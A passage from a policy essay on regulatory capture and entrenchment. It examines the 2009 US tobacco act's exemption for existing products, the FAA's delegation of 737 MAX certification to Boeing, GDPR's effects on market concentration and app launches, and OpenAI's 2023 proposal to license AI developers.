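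- A new product can use a shorter route if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. It must have the same characteristics, or differences that raise no new questions of public health. Minor changes can qualify for a still lighter exemption.
- Any other new product needs a full premarket review, in which the maker must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health".

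Products launched between the cut-off and March 2011 could stay on sale if their makers applied for equivalence by 22 March 2011.

An incumbent gains more from this kind of exemption than from a rule it must also pay to follow. If the $40 million safety rule in the earlier invented example had exempted products already on sale, the incumbent would have paid nothing and gained the full $200 million instead of $160 million. It would also have had no reason to keep the cost of compliance low unless it planned new products.

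The cut-off was the day Kennedy and Waxman introduced their bill. SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*, a wiki entry written with funding from an anti-smoking foundation, says Altria's lobbyists had circulated summaries to members of Congress before then. This shows that the company had early access to the bill, but not that it chose the date. Legislators had an innocent reason to choose that date, since a later one would have encouraged companies to rush products into shops while Congress debated.

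Congress could hardly have avoided some exemption for cigarettes. If every existing brand had needed to pass the public health test, few or none would have survived, and Myers wrote that no credible public health leader wanted to ban all cigarettes. It is harder to defend combining an exemption that has no end date with a demanding test for products that may be much less dangerous than cigarettes.

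### What happened to e-cigarettes

E-cigarettes had barely reached the United States by February 2007, so their makers had almost no older products to compare them with. The FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes in 2016. It received no equivalence applications for them in the five years to September 2024, according to its *SE Metrics for Acceptance and Review/Action Phases* (2026). Manufacturers had to use the full review instead.

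In 2016 the FDA estimated that a full application for a vaping device would typically cost several hundred thousand dollars. Altria's 2024 application for its On Plus nicotine pouches ran to more than 25,000 pages, according to CSP Daily News's *FDA frustration sees tobacco companies choosing new path*. The cost of such applications is largely fixed. In June 2026 a federal court in Florida found that the FDA had probably acted illegally by imposing costly tests on nicotine pouches without analysing the effect on small businesses, according to Law360's *FDA Rule For Nicotine Pouches Likely Flawed, Judge Says*.

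These are the totals for full applications from October 2019 to September 2025, added up from the annual counts in the FDA's *PMTA Acceptance Phase Metrics* (2025):

| | Number of products |
|---|---|
| Applications received | 26.6 million |
| Turned away at a preliminary stage | 24.9 million |
| Denied | 1.5 million |
| Authorised | 69, of which 39 were e-cigarettes |

The FDA authorised about one product for every 386,000 applications, but it was less strict than that ratio suggests. One company applied for more than 17 million products at once, and the FDA rejected most applications at a preliminary stage, often because they were incomplete. Among products that reached a final decision, it authorised about one in 22,000. Cigarettes faced a less demanding process. Those unchanged since 2007 needed no application. Between October 2019 and September 2024, the FDA found 149 new or altered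 cigarettes equivalent to older ones and 23 not equivalent, while companies withdrew 533.

The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application. GAO's *Tobacco Products*, a September 2026 review by Congress's auditor, found that the FDA took 507 days on average between 2018 and 2025. At the end of 2025, the FDA had still not finished reviewing almost 132,000 of the applications it had received in 2020 and 2021.

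The FDA authorised four e-cigarettes from the company Glas in May 2026 and an updated Juul device in August. That same month, a federal appeals court overturned the FDA's denials of more than 1.2 million flavoured vaping products. The court ruled that the agency had applied an unlawful standard that amounted to a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). In September, the FDA (2026) said it might replace its whole system for reviewing new products, partly because so many companies were selling products illegally.

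Some of the act's requirements for existing cigarettes have still not taken effect. Tobacco companies challenged the picture warnings, and in August 2026 a court upheld a further delay to them, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*.

### Whether Philip Morris gained

The law did not visibly increase Philip Morris's lead. By Altria's own figures, its share of cigarette sales fell from about half before the act to roughly 46% of a much smaller market in 2024. The share might have fallen further without the law, but there is no similar market exempt from the law to compare it with, of the kind California provided for airlines. Marlboro's popularity could also explain much of the company's continued lead.

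The exemption protected cigarettes as a whole, including Reynolds's Camel, against products that might replace them. Altria benefited from this while it depended on Marlboro, but it later needed alternatives of its own. In September 2026 it sued to overturn the FDA's review system (Rumney and Stempel, 2026, *Altria sues FDA over tobacco product review system*). Altria complained that the agency had burdened its nicotine pouches with red tape while foreign competitors ignored the rules and took market share. Subsidiaries of R.J. Reynolds, its old opponent, asked to join the case.

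A legal barrier to entry works only if the government enforces it. In this market, the barrier did much less to stop companies that broke the law than to hold back those that obeyed it, including Philip Morris, which had campaigned for regulation.

### Applying the test for capture

The 2001 bills come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's requirement of industry intent and action. Philip Morris drafted legislation, concealed its role and fought for terms that would have weakened the FDA. But neither bill became law, so this was a well-documented attempt at capture that failed.

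The case against the 2009 act is weaker. No federal agency had previously controlled how companies made or marketed cigarettes, and the act gave the FDA powers that Philip Morris had tried to deny it. A critic could argue more narrowly that the exemption for existing products benefited cigarette makers while harming the public. The record of e-cigarettes gives this some support, but McDaniel and Malone's documents do not show that Philip Morris sought the exemption, and Congress had other reasons to include it. The evidence suggests that the act entrenched cigarettes, but it does not prove regulatory capture.

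The alliance behind the act also fits Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model, apparently in its looser form, where the two groups simply want the same law. After the 2004 bill failed, a Philip Morris executive said publicly that the company had "partnered" with leading health organisations, and the organisations wrote to demand that it stop using the word. The health groups had reason to accept a law that also favoured the market leader if they thought it would save enough lives.

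More recent events raise the possibility of capture by weakening. Rumney and Stempel describe intensive lobbying of President Trump, with millions of dollars in donations to his election campaign, his inauguration and a new White House ballroom. They report that these efforts helped secure the first approvals of flavoured vapes, a faster route for nicotine pouches and a plan not to prioritise action against some unapproved products. In July 2026 health groups challenged that plan in court, arguing that it covered the two tobacco products young people use most (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA Complaint*, 2026).

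This evidence of intent and action is stronger than anything known about the 2009 exemption, but people disagree about what the public interest requires. The R Street Institute's *The Public Health Cost of FDA's Tobacco Review Delays* (2026) argues that slow reviews cause deaths by keeping smokers on cigarettes. If so, some of the changes the industry lobbied for may also benefit the public. Approving a product faster after a proper review is easier to defend than letting companies sell it without one.

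### Exempting products already on sale

Legislators often exempt existing products because withdrawing something people already use is disruptive, and because its makers will fight the bill less if it is exempt. The rule then applies only to newcomers and new products, even when the old products are more dangerous. A time limit on the exemption would reduce the advantage of existing products by giving them a few years to meet the same standard or leave the market.

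Such an exemption is worth more the longer the old product stays competitive. Marlboro has sold well for decades, but an AI model released before a cut-off date might be obsolete within a year. A shortcut for successors could matter more in AI. If a developer could get quick approval by showing that a new model closely resembled one it had already released, established companies could use that route repeatedly, while a company releasing its first model would face the full review.

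## Boeing and the delegation of aircraft certification

In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety in the United States, approved Boeing's 737 MAX as an update of a plane first certified in 1967, a shorter process than certifying a new design. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did most of the checking. Two of the new planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

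The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, blamed Boeing's mistakes and secrecy. It also blamed "regulatory capture" of the FAA, which here would mean that industry influence weakened regulation.

### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must show, mostly through analysis and tests, that the design meets the FAA's standards, and the FAA must find that it does. Each finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery.

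An updated model can qualify for an amended certificate, and the FAA may excuse it from some newer standards. Crew-alerting systems, which rank faults and warnings for the pilots, have been common in newly certified planes since 1982. Boeing argued that fitting a modern one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA agreed. A newcomer with a new design could not have used this exception.

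The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to make many of its findings. Its predecessor began appointing private individuals to do such work in the 1940s, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). In the 1950s the aircraft industry outgrew the agency's resources, and the agency began authorising whole companies. The 2005 rule merged these arrangements into one programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

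Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 "authorised representatives", and its managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. This saved the FAA from answering a stream of inquiries. But a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the change removed an important check, because engineers under the older system knew they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would.

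The case for delegation is that the people who designed a system usually understand it best. Aviation regulators in other countries delegate too. The FAA meant to hand over familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. On the MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%) in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016.

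Manufacturers had pressed for this. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on certification. A Boeing employee co-chaired the resulting advisory committee, and its recommendations led the FAA to expand ODA. AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* reported that industry representatives wanted still more delegation, and that a Boeing vice president thanked the FAA for the delegation it had already granted. Unions representing FAA staff warned that the agency had too few inspectors and engineers to supervise the existing representatives.

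The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 went further by requiring the FAA to delegate every function listed in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. The FAA describes delegation as "a privilege, not a right", but under the act the agency needed a reason to withhold it. Congress passed the act 19 months after the FAA approved the MAX, so the act cannot explain that approval.

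### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

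Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In June 2013, Boeing staff recorded that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorised representative agreed. A Boeing lawyer later told the House Transportation Committee that staff had met and decided to keep the name MCAS. According to the full record, they had decided to keep the name only for use within the company.

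The committee found several other gaps between what people at Boeing knew and what the FAA learned:

| Date | What people at Boeing knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared this, though at least four authorised representatives knew |
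| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS that could act at lower speeds | FAA test pilots knew, but the offices overseeing pilot training and Boeing's delegated work learned only after the first crash |
| June 2016 | An authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | Nothing, after colleagues discounted the concerns |
| August 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes | Nothing until after the first crash |

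FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to a failure like the one in the 2012 test within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than twice as long, but Boeing had no legal duty to report this.

Within hours of approving the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted training without a simulator, and estimated that pilots could complete the computer course in about two hours.

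### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew how to cut power to the tail control, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day the same plane took off with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

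Boeing and the FAA issued advisories to pilots in November, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft and then deleted the reference. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

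### Which failures were capture

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But it criticised the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to old models, and found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

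A shortage of expertise was part of the problem. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only 6 of them senior. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to arriving at a knife fight "with Nerf weapons". An understaffed regulator is easier to capture, but the understaffing itself counts as capture only if the industry helped cause it.

The FAA's dependence on Boeing for information was a separate weakness. Even a well-staffed FAA could not have considered the ten-second test if nobody had disclosed it. Such dependence becomes capture when a company uses its control of information to steer the regulator's decisions in its own favour. Boeing's plan to present MCAS as a minor addition comes close to this, because its staff recorded what they hoped the plan would avoid.

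The people doing the FAA's work also faced commercial pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing paid and supervised these employees while they exercised a public power. If pressure from their managers changed their findings, that was capture within the delegated system. The survey does not show how often this happened, and in some cases representatives broke no FAA rule by failing to report problems.

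In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. A company has less need to deceive a regulator that is already on its side, so the deception counts somewhat against the idea that Boeing had captured the whole agency. The officials who set training requirements might well have required more training if they had known the truth.

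The best evidence of capture comes from decisions in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. In one case, engine fragments could have cut a cable that controlled the MAX's rudder. Managers accepted a plan that let Boeing avoid a design change, overruling at least six FAA specialists who had refused to accept it and a safety review panel that had recommended against it.

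A former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed a steel container for the lithium batteries on Boeing's 787. Managers left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which chose not to enclose them. The FAA grounded the 787 in 2013 after battery fires, and then required a steel container.

In both cases the regulator deferred to a company, and in the second this visibly harmed safety. The cases are weaker evidence of why the managers deferred, since they may have honestly disagreed with the specialists. Many FAA staff suspected industry pressure. In a 2019–20 survey, 56% of respondents from the certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the staff invited across the FAA's safety organisation responded.

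Republicans on the House committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, also found serious problems. It concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. This is unusually direct evidence of industry action, and Boeing exerted this influence after the crashes had put both organisations under intense scrutiny.

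The evidence suggests capture in parts of the FAA's dealings with Boeing, and is stronger than in the tobacco case, but it does not show that capture fully explains the crashes. This was probably weak capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because passengers were still much safer with the FAA than with no regulator.

### The safety record under delegation

American airlines became very safe while manufacturers did much of the FAA's certification work. In August 2018, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in twenty years. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when there were between 10.5 and 11 million flights a year in the United States. After the MAX crashes, the FAA's acting head cited this record to foreign regulators as one death in 90 million flights carrying 7 billion passengers.

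These figures make it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in general, but they are much weaker evidence that the FAA supervised Boeing well in the 2010s. Both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so the American figures exclude them, even though the FAA had approved the planes. The record also reflects pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and many older designs. The 787 and the MAX were both certified under the ODA programme, and the FAA had to ground both. The House Transportation Committee thought the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

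### What the FAA took back and what it returned

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required the FAA to approve the people whom companies choose to act on the agency's behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. It also barred the FAA from delegating certain critical findings until the agency had checked the company's assumptions about how pilots would behave.

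The act also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, the panel reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA had meanwhile taken back the final check on each finished plane, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) described a trial that began in September 2025, in which Boeing and the FAA took turns each week inspecting planes and issuing certificates. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA said Boeing could resume the final checks for all MAX and 787 planes. The trial let the FAA directly compare company and government inspectors,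 though Boeing's inspectors knew the agency was watching.

Government inspectors did not catch everything either. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA itself had issued that plane's airworthiness certificate, as it had for every new MAX since 2019. After the accident, the agency capped production at 38 MAX planes a month, and by the summer of 2026 it had raised the limit to 47.

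The power returned to Boeing is to check whether each plane was built correctly. MCAS was a design flaw, so even a correctly built MAX had it. The successful trial therefore did not test whether Boeing's employees can judge new designs independently.

The MAX also kept its old exception for crew alerts, in modified form. The 2020 act set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify planes without modern alerting systems, and two MAX versions missed it. Congress waived the requirement for them in 2022 on condition that the whole MAX fleet eventually receive other safety improvements. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA certified the second of these versions, the MAX 10, in October 2026, and that this triggered the requirement for those improvements.

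Delegation has spread beyond aircraft certification. The FAA's *Airmen Certification Organization Designation Authorization (AC ODA)* explains that airlines and flight schools, among others, can now apply to test pilots and other aviation staff on the agency's behalf.

### Regulating companies that know more than the regulator

A regulator can safely delegate routine work only if it knows which work is routine. The FAA meant to review new and critical systems itself, but it delegated the review of MCAS to Boeing without understanding the system. An agency that delegates needs enough of its own specialists to question how a company classifies its products, including updates that the company presents as minor.

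Companies should have to report bad results and late design changes even when nobody has asked about them, because hiring specialists would not have uncovered the ten-second test. Employees who act for the regulator also need a way to reach it without going through their managers, and protection for their pay and jobs when they do.

Anthropic has cited the FAA as a model for regulating AI. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers at least as heavily as the FAA depends on manufacturers, and would have far fewer settled standards for checking their findings. It might also discover its mistakes more slowly. Flight data from the two crashes led investigators to MCAS, but harm from an AI model could be scattered across many users and hard to trace to a decision made during testing.

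## Market concentration after Europe's data protection law

The European Union (EU) passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began to apply it on 25 May 2018. The law limits how organisations collect, share and use personal data. It covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, so a company with €10 million in revenue could in theory be fined twice its revenue.

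Powerful business groups lobbied hard against the law, but companies were divided. Atikcan and Chalmers (2019), in *Choosing lobbying sides*, found that finance and retail firms faced particular costs and had reason to oppose it, while a large and varied group of firms with more lobbying power supported it. Some supporters may have expected to gain. Even so, the changes that followed seem to have come mostly from decisions by thousands of websites and app developers, which no incumbent had to arrange.

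### How websites changed their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors, host videos or add social media buttons. These vendors usually receive some personal data, such as a cookie that identifies the visitor's browser. The browser contacts each vendor directly, so researchers can see which vendors a site uses.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked more than 27,000 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. The researchers used software to open each home page as if the visitor were in France, first in the two days before the deadline and then 13 more times up to early December 2018. They compared each site with itself over time.

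| | Before the deadline | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Concentration index, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration index, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |

The index in the table is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition regulators use when they review mergers. It is the sum of the squares of all vendors' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Johnson and colleagues defined a vendor's share as its fraction of all links between websites and vendors. If every vendor had lost the same percentage of its websites, the index would not have changed.

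Overall concentration rose by 17% in the first week. This was a rise of only 25 points on the concentration index, which started low because the overall figure combines vendors that do not compete with one another. In audience measurement, where Google Analytics was dominant, the index rose from 4,116 to 4,355. American regulators at the time considered a market highly concentrated above 2,500 and used a rise of 100 points as a threshold for scrutinising mergers.

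Google's services made up 28.8% of all sites' links to vendors before the deadline and 31.9% a week later. Google's share grew because sites cut their links to its services by about 5% on average, and their links to all other vendors by about 18%. The proportion of sites using Google Analytics dropped from 78% to 72%. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell by 6%.

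### How long the effect lasted

By the end of 2018, the average number of vendors and the overall level of concentration had returned to their starting levels. Advertising, the category that regulators criticised most, was still about 6% more concentrated. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review of research on the law, cites the 17% rise in concentration and concludes that smaller firms are "increasingly disadvantaged". That rise mostly faded within about six months, so it is weak evidence for the conclusion.

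The recovery was less complete than the totals suggest. Sites restored only about a third of the links they had cut in the first week, and most of the rebound came from new links with other vendors. Three months after the deadline, the same sites still loaded 1.37 more vendors for American visitors than for French ones, which suggests the law was keeping vendor numbers down in Europe.

Weak enforcement may also explain part of the rebound, since EU regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues found the same pattern on two later occasions when pressure to comply increased. Between August and October 2020, as sites adopted a new industry system for recording visitors' consent, vendor use fell by 7% and the index rose by 24 points. Around a French enforcement deadline in April 2021, vendor use fell by nearly 4% and the index rose by 11 points.

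These repetitions matter because the law reached so widely that Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison. Some other cause could more easily explain a single drop in one week than three drops at three such moments. The data end in June 2021, so they cannot show whether stricter enforcement made the market permanently more concentrated.

### Why websites favoured large vendors

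A website that shares visitors' data with a vendor risks legal trouble if the vendor mishandles the data. The site's managers may know little about how a small advertising company works, but they may assume that Google has good lawyers and that a regulator would pursue Google first. Johnson and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, along with the simpler one that large vendors have better products. They tested neither directly.

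Several results fit the legal-risk explanation. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data and by only 6% among the rest. Sites with few European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. The sites with few European visitors had less European business to protect, but a fine would still have been based on their worldwide revenue.

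Other explanations look weaker. The index rose by 25 points both among sites with a consent tool and among sites without one, which is evidence against the idea that Google and Facebook gained because visitors consented more readily to vendors they recognised. No sizeable vendor disappeared in the first week, which is evidence against the idea that high compliance costs drove small vendors out of Europe. Size did not always help. Taboola, the leading vendor of adverts designed to blend in with a site's own articles, lost most of its contests with competitors, although there were only 23 of them.

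If legal risk was the main cause, small vendors lost business for a different reason than in Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs. A small vendor could have complied fully at little expense and still lost customers who felt safer with a well-known vendor.

### New apps after the law

Fixed compliance costs are a more likely explanation for the decline in mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, and 47% fewer new apps launched each quarter after the law took effect.

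In an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers mentioned paying for legal advice and data protection officers, which are largely fixed costs.

The apps that disappeared around the deadline had made up only about 3% of usage, so most people would hardly have missed them. The fall in new apps could matter much more, because developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually be 32% lower. Their main estimate assumes that the missing apps would have been as useful, on average, as the ones developers launched.

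In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), the computer scientists Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns argued that Google itself had caused much of the decline. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and then carried out its first large purge of outdated ones. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in March 2018, and another half a million were gone by the end of April, weeks before the law took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar drop in its total.

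This is a strong objection to blaming the law for the apps that disappeared. It is less damaging to the finding about new apps, because Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. But launches on both stores had started to fall before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, though the app boom may also have been fading for other reasons. Fewer newcomers would tend to protect established apps, but a fall in launches does not by itself show that the biggest developers gained.

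### Which firms pay most to comply

In American data, the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their budgets on regulatory compliance, although they would be expected to if compliance costs were fixed. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much of each firm's wage bill went on complying with regulation between 2002 and 2014. They scored more than 19,000 work tasks by how closely each related to regulation, then applied the scores to pay records from about 1.2 million workplaces.

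By the study's most cautious measure, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance. The share was highest in firms with around 500 employees, where it was about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest.

Exemptions can make the cost of regulation, as a share of wages, rise with firm size and then fall. Suppose a rule costs $250,000 a year in staff time, exempts firms with fewer than 500 employees, and applies in an industry where the average salary is $50,000. A firm with 400 employees pays nothing. A firm with 500 employees spends 1% of its wage bill on the rule, and a firm with 5,000 employees spends 0.1%. In practice, exemptions from different rules end at many different firm sizes, so the total burden climbs gradually as a firm grows and starts to shrink once most of the rules apply.

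Trebbi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. Changes in regulation affected small firms less, as we would expect if exemptions protected them, and large firms saved money by giving compliance work to specialists. The researchers also checked whether government agencies enforced the rules more strictly against firms of certain sizes, and found no evidence that differences in enforcement explained the pattern.

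Their study covers all kinds of regulation, but only in firms that already exist. It does not separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them, which may stop some people from starting a firm at all. The low figure for the smallest firms therefore does not prove that regulation is easy on newcomers. It does suggest that exemptions work but can leave the heaviest relative burden on medium-sized firms, which may be the most likely to challenge an incumbent.

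### Weighing privacy against competition

Neither GDPR study measures the value of the privacy that people gained, which was the purpose of the law. Janßen and colleagues report that the share of new apps requesting access to sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, fell from about 50% before the law to about 44% afterwards, though part of the fall continued an earlier trend. Apps that requested such access were also about twice as likely to disappear in the quarter when the law took effect. Some of the lost apps may have handled data in ways the law was meant to stop.

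Higher concentration can improve privacy. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) explains that a new tracking company makes the market less concentrated but may add one more firm that watches the same person. Someone who wants as few companies as possible to hold their data might prefer a market with a few large ones, while someone who fears how much Google knows would prefer a less concentrated market.

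The evidence therefore supports a charge of entrenchment, which is more limited than capture. The law probably helped the largest vendors gain market share for a time, and may have discouraged new apps for longer. The evidence falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture because it does not show that the law moved policy away from the public interest, or that Google or Facebook shaped it to hurt their competitors.

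### Comparison with rules for AI developers

Fixed compliance costs are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The fall in new apps is therefore a better guide to what might happen if a law placed the same duties on small companies that adapt existing models or build products with them. A size threshold could exempt those companies, but the American figures are a reason to check how much the rule would burden firms just above it.

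Customers' preference for large suppliers could carry over to AI more directly, because it does not depend on the supplier's compliance costs. A hospital that shared liability for an AI system's mistakes might choose the best-known developer even if a smaller one had an equally safe model. Exempting small developers from regulation would not solve this problem and could make it worse, since a cautious hospital may prefer a supplier that a regulator has examined. The law could reduce large developers' advantage by stating clearly when the developer is liable and when the customer is.

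Regulation might affect AI suppliers more slowly than the data protection law affected web vendors, and the effect might last longer. A website used 14 vendors on average and could drop several of them overnight, but a company that has built a product around one AI model may need months to replace it. The effect would also be harder to detect. Johnson and colleagues could count a website's vendors by opening its home page, whereas a company's choice of AI supplier is often private. A regulator that wanted to know whether its rules were favouring the largest developers would have to collect that information itself.

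## OpenAI's 2023 proposal to license AI developers

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like his own. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT less than six months earlier and was the most prominent AI developer in the world. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them, although Philip Morris had begun to campaign for federal regulation in 2000. Critics soon accused OpenAI of wanting the law to protect its lead, the same motive that R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard had seen in Philip Morris.

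### What Altman asked for

The clearest version of the proposal came when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a record of the hearing, Altman gave three:

- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
- Safety standards would include specific tests that a model had to pass before release. One might check whether the model could copy itself and escape from the company's control.
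- Independent experts would audit whether models met the standards, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) had asked for somewhat less. He suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements". A company that registers a model tells the government that the model exists, whereas a licensing requirement lets an official refuse permission.

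Altman was vague about which models would need a licence. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the computing power that went into a model, but that he would prefer one based on what the model could do, such as help create new biological agents or influence a person's behaviour or beliefs. Influence over beliefs is a very loose test, and Altman had already told another senator that the persuasive power of AI models was among his greatest concerns. Yet he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the work people do. Under that version, a company that caught up with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would not have needed a licence.

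Altman also raised the danger to smaller companies himself. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman said regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google". He warned against a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would still face some rules, though lighter ones, because small models could also do great harm.

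Altman's willingness to exempt small developers from licensing is only modest evidence against the idea that he wanted to shut them out, because there was no bill yet and he gave up nothing by making a promise about its terms. The exemption would also have done little for a well-funded challenger approaching the frontier. It also left open whether a developer such as Meta could publish an open-weight model above the threshold. A cautious agency might have refused a licence because nobody could recall the copies.

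### Warnings about capture at the hearing

The senators and the other witnesses were already aware of the risk of capture. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported a new agency, warned that it might only appear to act while its burdens "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that litigation could take a decade or more. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, thought that companies would easily outmaneuver any agency that lacked scientific expertise.

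Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules, and Altman said he loved his current job. When Kennedy asked whether other people were qualified, Altman offered to send recommendations. The offer, though neither secret nor improper, would have let the best-known company in the industry suggest who should regulate it.

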